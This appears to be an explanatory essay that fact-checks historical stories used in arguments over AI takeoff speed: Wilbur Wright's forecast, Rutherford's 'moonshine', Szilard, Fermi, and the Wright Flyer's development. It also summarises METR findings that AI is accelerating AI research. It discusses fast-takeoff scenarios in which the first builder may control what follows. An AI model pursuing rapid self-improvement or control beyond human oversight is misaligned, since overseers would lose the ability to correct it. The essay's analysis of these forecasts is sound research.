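# Checking the stories about past technologies used in arguments over AI takeoff speed

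## How past technologies entered the argument about takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as a human to transforming the economy or far exceeding human ability. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last and how much warning will come before it. A fast takeoff lasts somewhere between days and about a year, and the world sees little intermediate change before it. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI visibly changes the world for years beforehand.

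*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the disagreement matters for what people should do now. If takeoff is slow, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from the failures, and governments have time to react, but many competing companies and states will shape the outcome and nobody will control it. If takeoff is fast, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can test them on the systems they are meant for, and whoever builds the first system may control what follows.

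Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so both sides argue from technologies whose histories are known: the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb, the engines that replaced working horses, and the electric motors that factories took decades to use well.

### What "slow" means

The words fast and slow have shifted over the years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives the scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that puts the line somewhere else. Takeoff is slow, on Christiano's test, if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (The same should hold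 further back, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.)

World output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, nearly seven times the present rate, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output would therefore grow as much in four years as it now does in 25, and then grow faster still. This would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

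AI Impacts, a research group that studies such precedents, applied Christiano's test to published estimates of gross world product. For each doubling of output, it checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. One was a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, which is less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. As far as estimates of ancient output can show, a takeoff that failed the test would be the first exception in about five thousand years.

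Even a takeoff that passes can feel sudden to the people living through it. A LessWrong discussion titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast* has a simple model of why. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the numbers run like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
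| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output roughly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and any growth in human output makes it a full doubling. The one-year doubling comes after that, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet in year 2 AI accounts for a tenth of the economy, and an observer could still take the growth for a healthy boom. Three years later, AI produces three times as much as all human workers.

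World output is also only one possible measure of takeoff speed. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point at which it could do all of them, and gives about a 50 percent chance that this takes under three years. If both points are defined by AI research tasks instead, the chance falls to about 30 percent. The forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both cases, but the second period starts earlier because the forecaster expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

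### How the stories came in

The comparisons go back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on a blog. Hanson based his argument on how the world economy had moved between modes of growth, and he expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution changed the world over decades, as inventors improved gears, then built steam engines, then railways, and nobody can name the day on which the world industrialised. Yudkowsky expected the critical period to last between a few hours and a few years, because AI systems would help to build better ones.

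Christiano took over the gradualist side with the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which contains the doubling test. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's favoured examples are the two great economic revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output, all of which improved along fairly regular curves. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

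The essay's argument has two steps. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one would already transform the world almost as much. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the conversation with Christiano that followed contains most of the fast-takeoff stories. Yudkowsky was mostly willing to grant the first step, since a determined historian can always find a precursor, but objected to the second.

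Yudkowsky argued that having 95 percent of a technology does not reliably bring even 10 percent of its effect. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, in Chicago in 1942, and that the nuclear systems people had built until then gave little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". No cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year before it and carried a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new AI technology, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. The most important example for his argument was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

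Christiano had already responded to the chimpanzee example in his essay, and his response applies to the other stories as well. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so those abilities could stay undeveloped and then improve suddenly once selection began to favour them. Companies, however, will be working directly on making AI useful. They would soon notice a cheap change that made a product ten times better, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano had shown that AI might differ from the evolutionary case, then assumed smooth progress by default without explaining why the underlying technology should progress smoothly.

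By then each side had a stock of precedents that the other did not accept. The blog calls this "reference class tennis", in which players answer one analogy with another. One player says AI is an invention like the computer, which needed decades of piecemeal work, and the other replies that it is like the atomic bomb, which went from impossible to destroying cities in a day. Yudkowsky had gone through many of the same cases in a 2013 paper and decided that they contradicted each other too much to settle anything, but he was still using them in 2021.

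Two essays from 2025 added new historical examples. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses the slow electrification of factories to argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. Andy Jones's "Horses" contrasts the steady improvement of engines with the abrupt disappearance of working horses, and warns that the same could happen to human workers.

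### Capability, adoption and impact

Many of these exchanges go wrong because the two sides measure different things, such as capability (what a technology can do), adoption (how widely people use it), or impact (how it changes output or power).

Suppose a hypothetical crane can unload a cargo ship without dockworkers. In its first season, it outperforms the best crew in the port. After ten years, a fifth of the world's ports have bought one. Shipping costs barely change until year twenty, by which time the ports have rebuilt their quays around it. One writer could report that the crane overtook human dockworkers in a season, and another that it took twenty years to make any difference. They could agree on all the facts, since the first is describing the crane's performance and the second its effect on shipping costs.

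Sorted this way, the main stories look less like rival answers to one question:

| Who | Story | What it mostly measures | Used to argue that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson | Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions | Impact | change builds up over decades |
| Christiano | Ships, computers, chess programs | Capability | a slightly worse version comes first |
| Yudkowsky | Nuclear pile, Wright Flyer, Bitcoin | Capability, then impact | precursors can have almost no effect |
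| Narayanan and Kapoor | Electric motors in factories | Adoption and impact | useful technology spreads slowly |
| Jones | Engines and working horses | Capability, then adoption | steady progress can end in sudden replacement |

Both sides of the argument cite slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a reason to expect gradual change, while Yudkowsky uses it to argue that change could be sudden. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, and in his 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. If similar delays hold back weaker AI, it never visibly changes the world, and the first system strong enough to bypass them arrives with little warning. On this view, world output stays near its usual trend until that system arrives. Christiano's test looks only at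 impact, so its result could be "fast" even if capability had risen smoothly.

Threshold effects are similar, in that the outcome changes suddenly when a steadily changing quantity passes a critical level. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a made-up example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Progress is equally fast in the year it goes from 5 to 15 and the year it goes from 66 to 200, but the first year produces a minor paper about a benchmark and the second changes society completely.

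A threshold effect is easy to confuse with a discontinuity, which is a jump in the measured quantity itself, above its previous trend. The size of a discontinuity is usually given in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record for some machine had been rising by 2 units a year and a new design added 300 at once, that would be a discontinuity of 150 years, and anything over 100 counts as large. The result depends on which metric someone chooses to track. A new explosive might be far ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram but on trend in cost per unit of energy.

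Three more terms come from economics and the history of technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its potential users after it first works. A general purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that other inventions keep improving. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. If a factory produces 5 percent more with the same workers and machines, that 5 percent counts as total factor productivity. Economists often look there for the payoff from a general purpose technology, but it can stay flat for a long time while diffusion is well under way.

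### What AI itself now shows

In 2008, and to a large extent in 2021, people arguing about takeoff speed had little direct evidence to set against the analogies. By late 2026 there is a good deal, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines its main measure, the time horizon, as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart on 20 November with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer,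 and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models lag on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Two weeks before that update, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI's own contribution to the research probably causing most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers,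 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson's reason was that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, although a doubling of speed without hitting that limit rules out the strongest versions of this worry. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenged estimates extrapolated from METR's chart by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.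 For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Almost all of this is about capability, mostly at tasks with clear success criteria. None of it covers world output, the quantity in Christiano's test. So people still use older technologies to argue about two questions: whether a feedback loop that has started will keep going, and how quickly a capable system changes anything outside the laboratory.

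### Four questions for every story

A historical story can fail as evidence in several ways, so a story that passes one check may well fail another. The same four questions apply whether the story is used to argue for a fast takeoff or a slow one.

- Is the fact right? Some of these anecdotes have passed through many retellings, and a date, a quotation or a percentage can drift along the way.
- What quantity does it describe? A true statement about how fast factories bought electric motors says little about how fast the motors improved. Nor does a jump in explosive energy per kilogram tell anyone how quickly the military balance changed.
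- How did the case come to be chosen? People remember the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb partly because they were dramatic, while decades of small improvements to ships leave no anecdote behind. That is a selection effect, and it can work for gradualists too, if they pick industries with long and tidy records.
- What does it imply about AI? A nuclear pile has a critical point because each fission can set off more than one further fission. If AI has something that works the same way, perhaps in the loop of AI improving AI, the story carries over. Otherwise it shows that abrupt technologies exist, which Christiano never denied.

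## Quotations: experts who said flight and atomic energy were far away

Some stories in the takeoff debate quote an expert who said that an invention was impossible or decades away, shortly before somebody built it. People tell these stories to argue that powerful AI could arrive with little warning, even for the researchers who build it. The stories depend on exact words and dates, and several have changed in the retelling.

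### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In August 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright went home to Ohio after disappointing glider tests in North Carolina. Their new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur told Orville how long he thought it would be before people could fly, and three versions of the remark survive.

The gloomiest quotation comes from an authorised biography, *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943), which gives Wilbur's belief on the way home as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" Orville read the manuscript and corrected mistakes in it, so the phrase probably reflects his memory. But the conversation had taken place 42 years earlier, and Wilbur had died in 1912.

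Wilbur's own accounts give shorter times. On 5 November 1908, accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France in Paris, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had avoided predictions ever since. In another account, he wrote that he had expected people to fly some day, "but that it would not be within our lifetime." Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces this account without a date.

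"Fifty years" is the best supported of the three versions because Wilbur said it himself, in public, on a known date. It is also roughly consistent with "not within our lifetime", since he was 34 in 1901 and would have been 84 fifty years later. The thousand years is probably an exaggeration from later retellings, as Mississippi State University suggests. Still, all three versions are recollections. The closest thing to evidence from the time is a letter in which the brothers' sister Katharine told their father that the brothers had little to say about flying and could only talk about how disagreeable one of their camp companions had been.

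Yudkowsky uses the fifty-year version in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, his 2017 essay on why nobody should wait for a clear sign that AI is close. He has the facts right. The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, about 28 months after the remark. But Wilbur made it when he was discouraged after a bad season, and the discouragement did not last long. According to Kelly, the engineer Octave Chanute pressed the brothers to continue, and before Christmas 1901 they had tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. So Wilbur's remark came just before the measurements that made a working aeroplane possible.

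### The New York Times and Simon Newcomb

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted flying machine over the Potomac, and it fell into the river. The New York Times ran a mocking editorial two days later, 69 days before the Wrights flew. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell 2025) quotes the passage that made the editorial famous. In it, the writer supposes that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to evolve easy flight and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, and concludes that mathematicians and mechanics might manage a flying machine in one to ten million years.

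The quotation is genuine, but it is poor evidence about experts. An editorial writer was making fun of a public failure, and the millions of years come from invented numbers about birds. At most it shows what an educated newspaper reader might have found funny that autumn. (Funnell's article has a slip of its own. It gives 260 metres as the greatest height the Wrights reached, when that was the length of their longest flight.)

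Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the time, published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in the magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. He argued from geometry that a bigger flying machine is at a disadvantage, because doubling every dimension multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He also thought that an aeroplane that stayed up only by moving fast would have no safe way to stop.

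The geometry is correct. The Wrights had met the same difficulty as boys, when the larger copies they built of a toy helicopter would not fly. But the geometry shows only that flight gets harder as machines get bigger. Whether a machine large enough to carry a person was too big to fly depended on the lift of real wings and the weight of real engines, and the Wrights had measured both by then.

Newcomb is also quoted as calling flight by heavier-than-air machines "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", a blunter line that is usually dated 1902 and given without a source. His October 1903 article is safer to cite. In it, a capable scientist from a neighbouring field, without access to the best data, reached the wrong answer two months before the Wright brothers flew.

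### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's walk

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a story about atomic energy to show how hard breakthroughs are to predict. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem "went from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours."

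The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the *Times* report, which gives the context for Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms with a new accelerator. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it had carried, but on average, he said, "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". The word "moonshine" appears in the next sentence. He was right about protons, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that the remark is true of a single reaction, though not of a chain reaction.

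Later accounts soon left out the protons. Four days after the *Times* report, *Nature* reported that Rutherford had warned those who looked for power in atomic transmutation that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". Szilard later remembered the remark as being about the large-scale liberation of atomic energy in general. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* says Rutherford dismissed net energy from fission, although fission was not discovered until five years after the speech.

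The historian of science John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford was being candid. *Advent calendar #23* summarises an article in which Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release nuclear energy, and that he deliberately talked the idea down in the hope of delaying a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes Rutherford as afraid that people would unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace.

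Jenkin's claim that Rutherford was hiding his expectations is hard to test, because Rutherford would have given much the same speech if he had real doubts. If Jenkin is right, the most famous expert mistake in the collection was not a mistake. Otherwise, Rutherford was correct about the experiments done so far but overconfident in the sweeping phrase he added.

Szilard's side of the story is also uncertain, because he told it in two ways, as the historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View*. In one version he had the idea on 12 September, as soon as he read the report. In the other it came to him in early October, after weeks of worrying at the problem. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him away from the lecture on the 11th, but she calls this surmise. Popular accounts nearly always use the earlier date. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*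 article gives 12 September without qualification, and a column in UnHerd dates the idea to "literally the day after" the speech.

Szilard imagined an element whose atoms absorb one neutron and give off two. Those two would hit two more atoms and release four, and so on, until about eighty doublings had reached every atom in a kilogram of material. But he did not know of any element that behaved this way. His 1934 patent application proposed, among other things, that carbon and beryllium might pass single and double neutrons back and forth, but he had no good evidence for that. It also suggested a simpler reaction in which beryllium would turn one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy.

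In 1938 Szilard tested indium, another candidate, found an ordinary explanation for its odd behaviour, and gave up on the chain reaction. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard about it in January, and on the 26th he sent a telegram to take his letter back. He gives this account in reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*.

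| Event | Date | Time since Rutherford's remark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Szilard's idea | 12 September or early October 1933 | 1 day or about 3 weeks |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 5 years |
| Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from fission | 3 March 1939 | 5½ years |
| First reactor, in Chicago | 2 December 1942 | 9 years |
| First atomic bomb | July 1945 | 12 years |
| First electricity from a reactor | 1951 | 18 years |

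Russell's twenty-four hours is the time between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea, according to one of Szilard's two accounts. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, places that idea five years before fission, nine before a self-sustaining reaction and twelve before the bomb. Rutherford had been talking about a source of power, which was still eighteen years away when Szilard went for his walk.

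### Fermi's ten per cent

Enrico Fermi's doubts in 1939 look like the best example of an insider failing to foresee a technology, because he went on to build the Chicago reactor. In Yudkowsky's version, three years before Fermi ran a chain reaction in uranium, he was 90 percent confident that it was impossible.

Fermi's figure of ten per cent comes from Szilard's reminiscences. Early in 1939, he worried that splitting uranium might release neutrons and so make a bomb possible. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it.

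Yudkowsky's arithmetic is fair, but "impossible" is stronger than anything Fermi said. Physicists had known about fission for only a few weeks, and Fermi was guessing at a quantity that neither he nor Szilard had yet measured. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already raised it at a private meeting in Washington. Despite his low estimate, he was setting up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Zinn saw them on 3 March, and Fermi's experiment also showed them after he borrowed their neutron source.

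Some of his caution was also sensible. That spring Fermi, Szilard and their colleague Herbert Anderson came to believe that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek then visited and explained that it would not, because too much water would absorb the neutrons, and with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting.

The only account of the conversation about ten per cent comes from the other party to the disagreement, speaking many years later. Even if he remembered it perfectly, one success cannot show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, because things with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off. He says he has lost the citation, so the quotation should not be used as evidence until someone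 finds the source.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, introduces new errors. It skips from Szilard's idea at the street crossing in 1933 to his talk with Rabi and Fermi, omitting more than five years and the discovery of fission, so Fermi seems to be dismissing an idea that was already complete. It also says Fermi lost the argument over secrecy, but in Szilard's own account of 1939, Fermi won. Once a French team had published its results, Fermi insisted on publishing too, and the *Physical Review* printed both Columbia University papers on 15 April. American physicists began to withhold such results only in 1940.

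### What Yudkowsky concludes from them

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

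Some people propose starting work on AI safety only when advanced AI is visibly close. Yudkowsky replies that no event will serve as an alarm that it is close, and he uses the quotations to show that even the people developing a technology may not know how close they are. He argues that when experts say "fifty years", they mostly mean that they cannot yet see how to do it, which feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two.

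Yudkowsky adds that a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, so outsiders such as Newcomb have even less chance of seeing it coming. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Rutherford's generation did this when splitting atoms took laborious bombardment, and Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers who spend their nights coaxing models to work make the same kind of mistake.

His evidence from AI itself includes a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked the same question about every task, and they said 44 years. One reader of the essay pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their last answer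 later. Even so, the two answers differ by 77 years because of how the questionnaire was written, so the forecast is not worth much.

In the corrected history, Szilard is a better example for Yudkowsky than Rutherford is. By December 1938 Szilard had spent five years looking for a chain reaction and very much wanted to find one. He gave up in the same month that two chemists found the missing element. His letter to the Admiralty is dated, so the example doesn't rely on his memory.

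### Remembered pessimists and forgotten optimists

These quotations are a biased sample. People remember a pessimist who was wrong by two years more readily than an optimist who was wrong by a century, because the pessimist's story is funny. In 1809 Sir George Cayley, a pioneer of the science of flight, wrote that he was "perfectly confident" people would soon carry their families and goods by air more safely than by sea. The Wrights first flew 94 years later. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was selling electricity.

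Experts have also made wrong predictions about AI, and several examples appear in the chapter where Russell tells the story of Szilard. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its official start, thought a selected group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Early work on machine translation and machine learning then fell short of expectations, and a 1973 report for the British government found that no part of the field had delivered the major impact promised. Russell also mentions experts who were too pessimistic and thought a computer would not beat the best human Go players until 2097, if ever, though AlphaGo did so in 2016 and 2017.

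Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and that those people were right. He claims only that people at the time could not tell whether it was far away or near. To test that, someone would have to collect all the forecasts, including the dull ones that came true, because a list of famous mistakes cannot show how often experts are wrong. A fair study of inventions likewise needs a sample that wasn't picked for drama.

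A wrong forecast does not show that the expert who made it reasoned badly. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the successful one, the expected wait is twenty rolls. If Wilbur had correctly put the chance of success at 2 percent a year, the average wait would have been fifty years, but flight would still have come within two years about 4 percent of the time. With enough experts on record, a few will be this far off however good their judgment is. The comparison does support Yudkowsky in one respect, because nobody watching the die gets any warning.

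These quotations don't bear directly on takeoff speed, because slow progress can surprise people who aren't paying attention as easily as fast progress can. Wilbur's guess was wrong by almost half a century, but his gliders could have been improving quickly or slowly in the meantime.

The quotations support starting safety work before there is agreement that AI is close, which is what Yudkowsky used them to argue. That advice also holds for a slow takeoff. One reader complained under the essay that Yudkowsky and his colleagues simply assume AI will quickly surpass human ability. Another replied that they argue for that separately, and listed other works.

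## Engineering histories: the aeroplane and the atomic bomb

The Wrights kept diaries, letters and measurements, so historians can follow how their machines improved from season to season. The records of the atomic bomb project are even fuller. Yudkowsky uses both inventions to argue that a technology can arrive without a weaker version that can do most of the same things, but whether he is right depends on what one measures.

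### From a kite to an aeroplane

By 1899, when Wilbur Wright took up flight seriously, several people had already left the ground. Otto Lilienthal had made glides of about 230 metres in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. Clément Ader's steam-powered machine had hopped 56 metres at a height of about 20 centimetres in France in 1890, and Hiram Maxim's four-ton biplane had lifted a few inches off its rails in England in 1894. But nobody had a reliable way to control a machine in the air. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, Wilbur expected to base his wings on other people's data and get his engine from the car industry, so he began with control.

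In July 1899, while selling an inner tube in the brothers' bicycle shop, Wilbur Wright idly twisted the empty box and saw its two ends turn in opposite directions. Wings that twisted like this would have more lift on one side than the other, and a pilot could use the difference to keep his balance. Wilbur successfully tested the idea on a kite with a 1.5-metre span.

The brothers' first full-size glider, in 1900, responded well to the controls but had too little lift. They had calculated that it would carry a pilot in a wind of 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted 3 degrees. It needed more than 25 miles an hour and almost 20 degrees, and they glided for less than two minutes in the whole season. In 1901 they built the largest glider anyone had tried to fly. Its best glides covered almost 120 metres, but the lift was again far less than they had calculated, and when Wilbur tried to turn,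 the glider swung the other way. He made his gloomy forecast about human flight on the journey home.

Back in Dayton, the brothers began to doubt the published numbers. Engineers calculated lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of the speed, a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle, and a constant for air pressure. For nearly 150 years they had set this constant at 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their own glides and Weather Bureau figures that it should be 0.0033, which meant a wing gave only about two thirds of the lift engineers expected. But the 1901 glider had produced only one third, so its wings were probably poorly shaped too.

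To find a better wing, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, with balances made of bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades. In about three weeks they systematically measured 38 model wings. Their 1902 glider had longer, narrower and flatter wings. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it, but it sometimes spun into the ground during a turn. Orville, lying awake after too much coffee, worked out that the fixed tail was the cause. With a movable tail, the glider became the first aircraft that a pilot could fully control.

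It still needed an engine and propellers. The brothers found that shipbuilders had no usable theory of propellers, so they made their own by treating a propeller as a wing that moves in a spiral. No manufacturer would supply a light enough engine, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights in the new Flyer, of about 37, 53, 61 and 260 metres, before a gust of wind wrecked it. Their four years of research had cost less than $1,000. The US government had offered Samuel Langley up to $50,000, and his piloted machine had fallen into the Potomac for the second time nine days before the brothers' flights.

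### The 1905 machine

*How The Airplane Learned To Fly*, in *Invention & Technology* magazine, calls the 1903 Flyer possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly. In 1904 the Wright brothers moved to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture near Dayton where the air was thinner and the wind unreliable, and they needed 28 attempts to beat their best distance from Kitty Hawk. They then built a catapult to launch the machine, and on 20 September Wilbur flew the first full circle. A beekeeping magazine published the first eyewitness account of a flight. By the end of the season the brothers had made 105 flights, totalling about 45 minutes in the air.

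The 1905 season also began badly. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *1905* describes eight flights, all under 20 seconds and all ending in damage, and a crash in July that threw Orville out through the top wing. The brothers then enlarged the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, by more than half and moved it further forward. The one remaining problem was that the machine sometimes failed to level out after a turn. In September Orville was drifting towards a tree when he pushed the nose down to land and found that the extra speed restored control. On 5 October Wilbur flew 39 kilometres in 39 and a half minutes and landed only because he had run out of fuel.

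| Date | Machine | Longest flight | Engine | Control in the air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1890 | Ader's steam aeroplane | 56 m | Yes | None |
| 1891–96 | Lilienthal's gliders | about 230 m | No | Pilot swings his body |
| 1901 | Wright glider | almost 120 m | No | Partial |
| 1902 | Wright glider | about 190 m | No | Full |
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer | 260 m | Yes | Poor |
| August 1904 | Second Wright Flyer | about 400 m | Yes | Poor |
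| October 1905 | Third Wright Flyer | 39 km | Yes | Full |

The Wright brothers' flights of 1903 went barely farther than Lilienthal's glides. The Flyer was new because it combined an engine, a pilot and some control in one machine that could take off from level ground. The brothers had improved the parts in measurable steps, and the combination first worked on a single morning, which makes Kitty Hawk a threshold effect. The largest gain in distance came afterwards, when the record rose 150-fold in 22 months.

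### How long aeroplanes took to matter

For nearly three years after October 1905, the Wrights did not fly. The American, British and French governments had all declined to buy their aeroplane, partly because the brothers refused to show it to any buyer who had not first agreed a price. They took it apart and hid the pieces until 1908.

The US Army bought its first Wright aeroplane in 1909. Italian pilots dropped bombs on Libya in 1911. In 1914, eleven years after the Wrights' first powered flight at Kitty Hawk, the armies of the First World War began to rely on aircraft to find the enemy. Commercial success took much longer. A scheduled passenger service opened in Florida in January 1914, carrying one passenger at a time, and closed within months. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, was one of the first airliners that could make money from passengers alone. Ships carried more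 people across the Atlantic than aircraft did until the late 1950s.

One effect did arrive suddenly, when two British airmen flew a converted bomber non-stop across the Atlantic in 1919. AI Impacts calculates in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that the speed at which an army could send a weapon across the ocean jumped 351 years ahead of its earlier trend. Aeroplanes' range had grown until it reached from Newfoundland to Ireland, so their speed now counted for ocean crossings too, though it had not suddenly increased that year.

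Airspeed rose fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 miles an hour, 310 more than the previous record. Records had been rising by about 16 miles an hour each year, so the jump equalled 19 years of progress. From the record just before the jump until 1965, records rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year, including the jump.

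The one exception may be largely due to the rules for official records. An American rocket plane, the Bell X-1, had secretly reached 891 miles an hour in 1947, but it did not qualify because it launched from under a bomber in mid-air. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes the British aircraft as an attempt to catch up after Britain had fallen far behind in supersonic design. So the highest speed aircraft had actually reached probably rose more smoothly than the official record.

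These records show that the Flyer's successors improved gradually, and the official speed record did not pass 100 miles an hour until 1912. The records can't show whether the Flyer itself was a discontinuity, because there was no earlier trend in powered airspeed to compare it with.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano each got right

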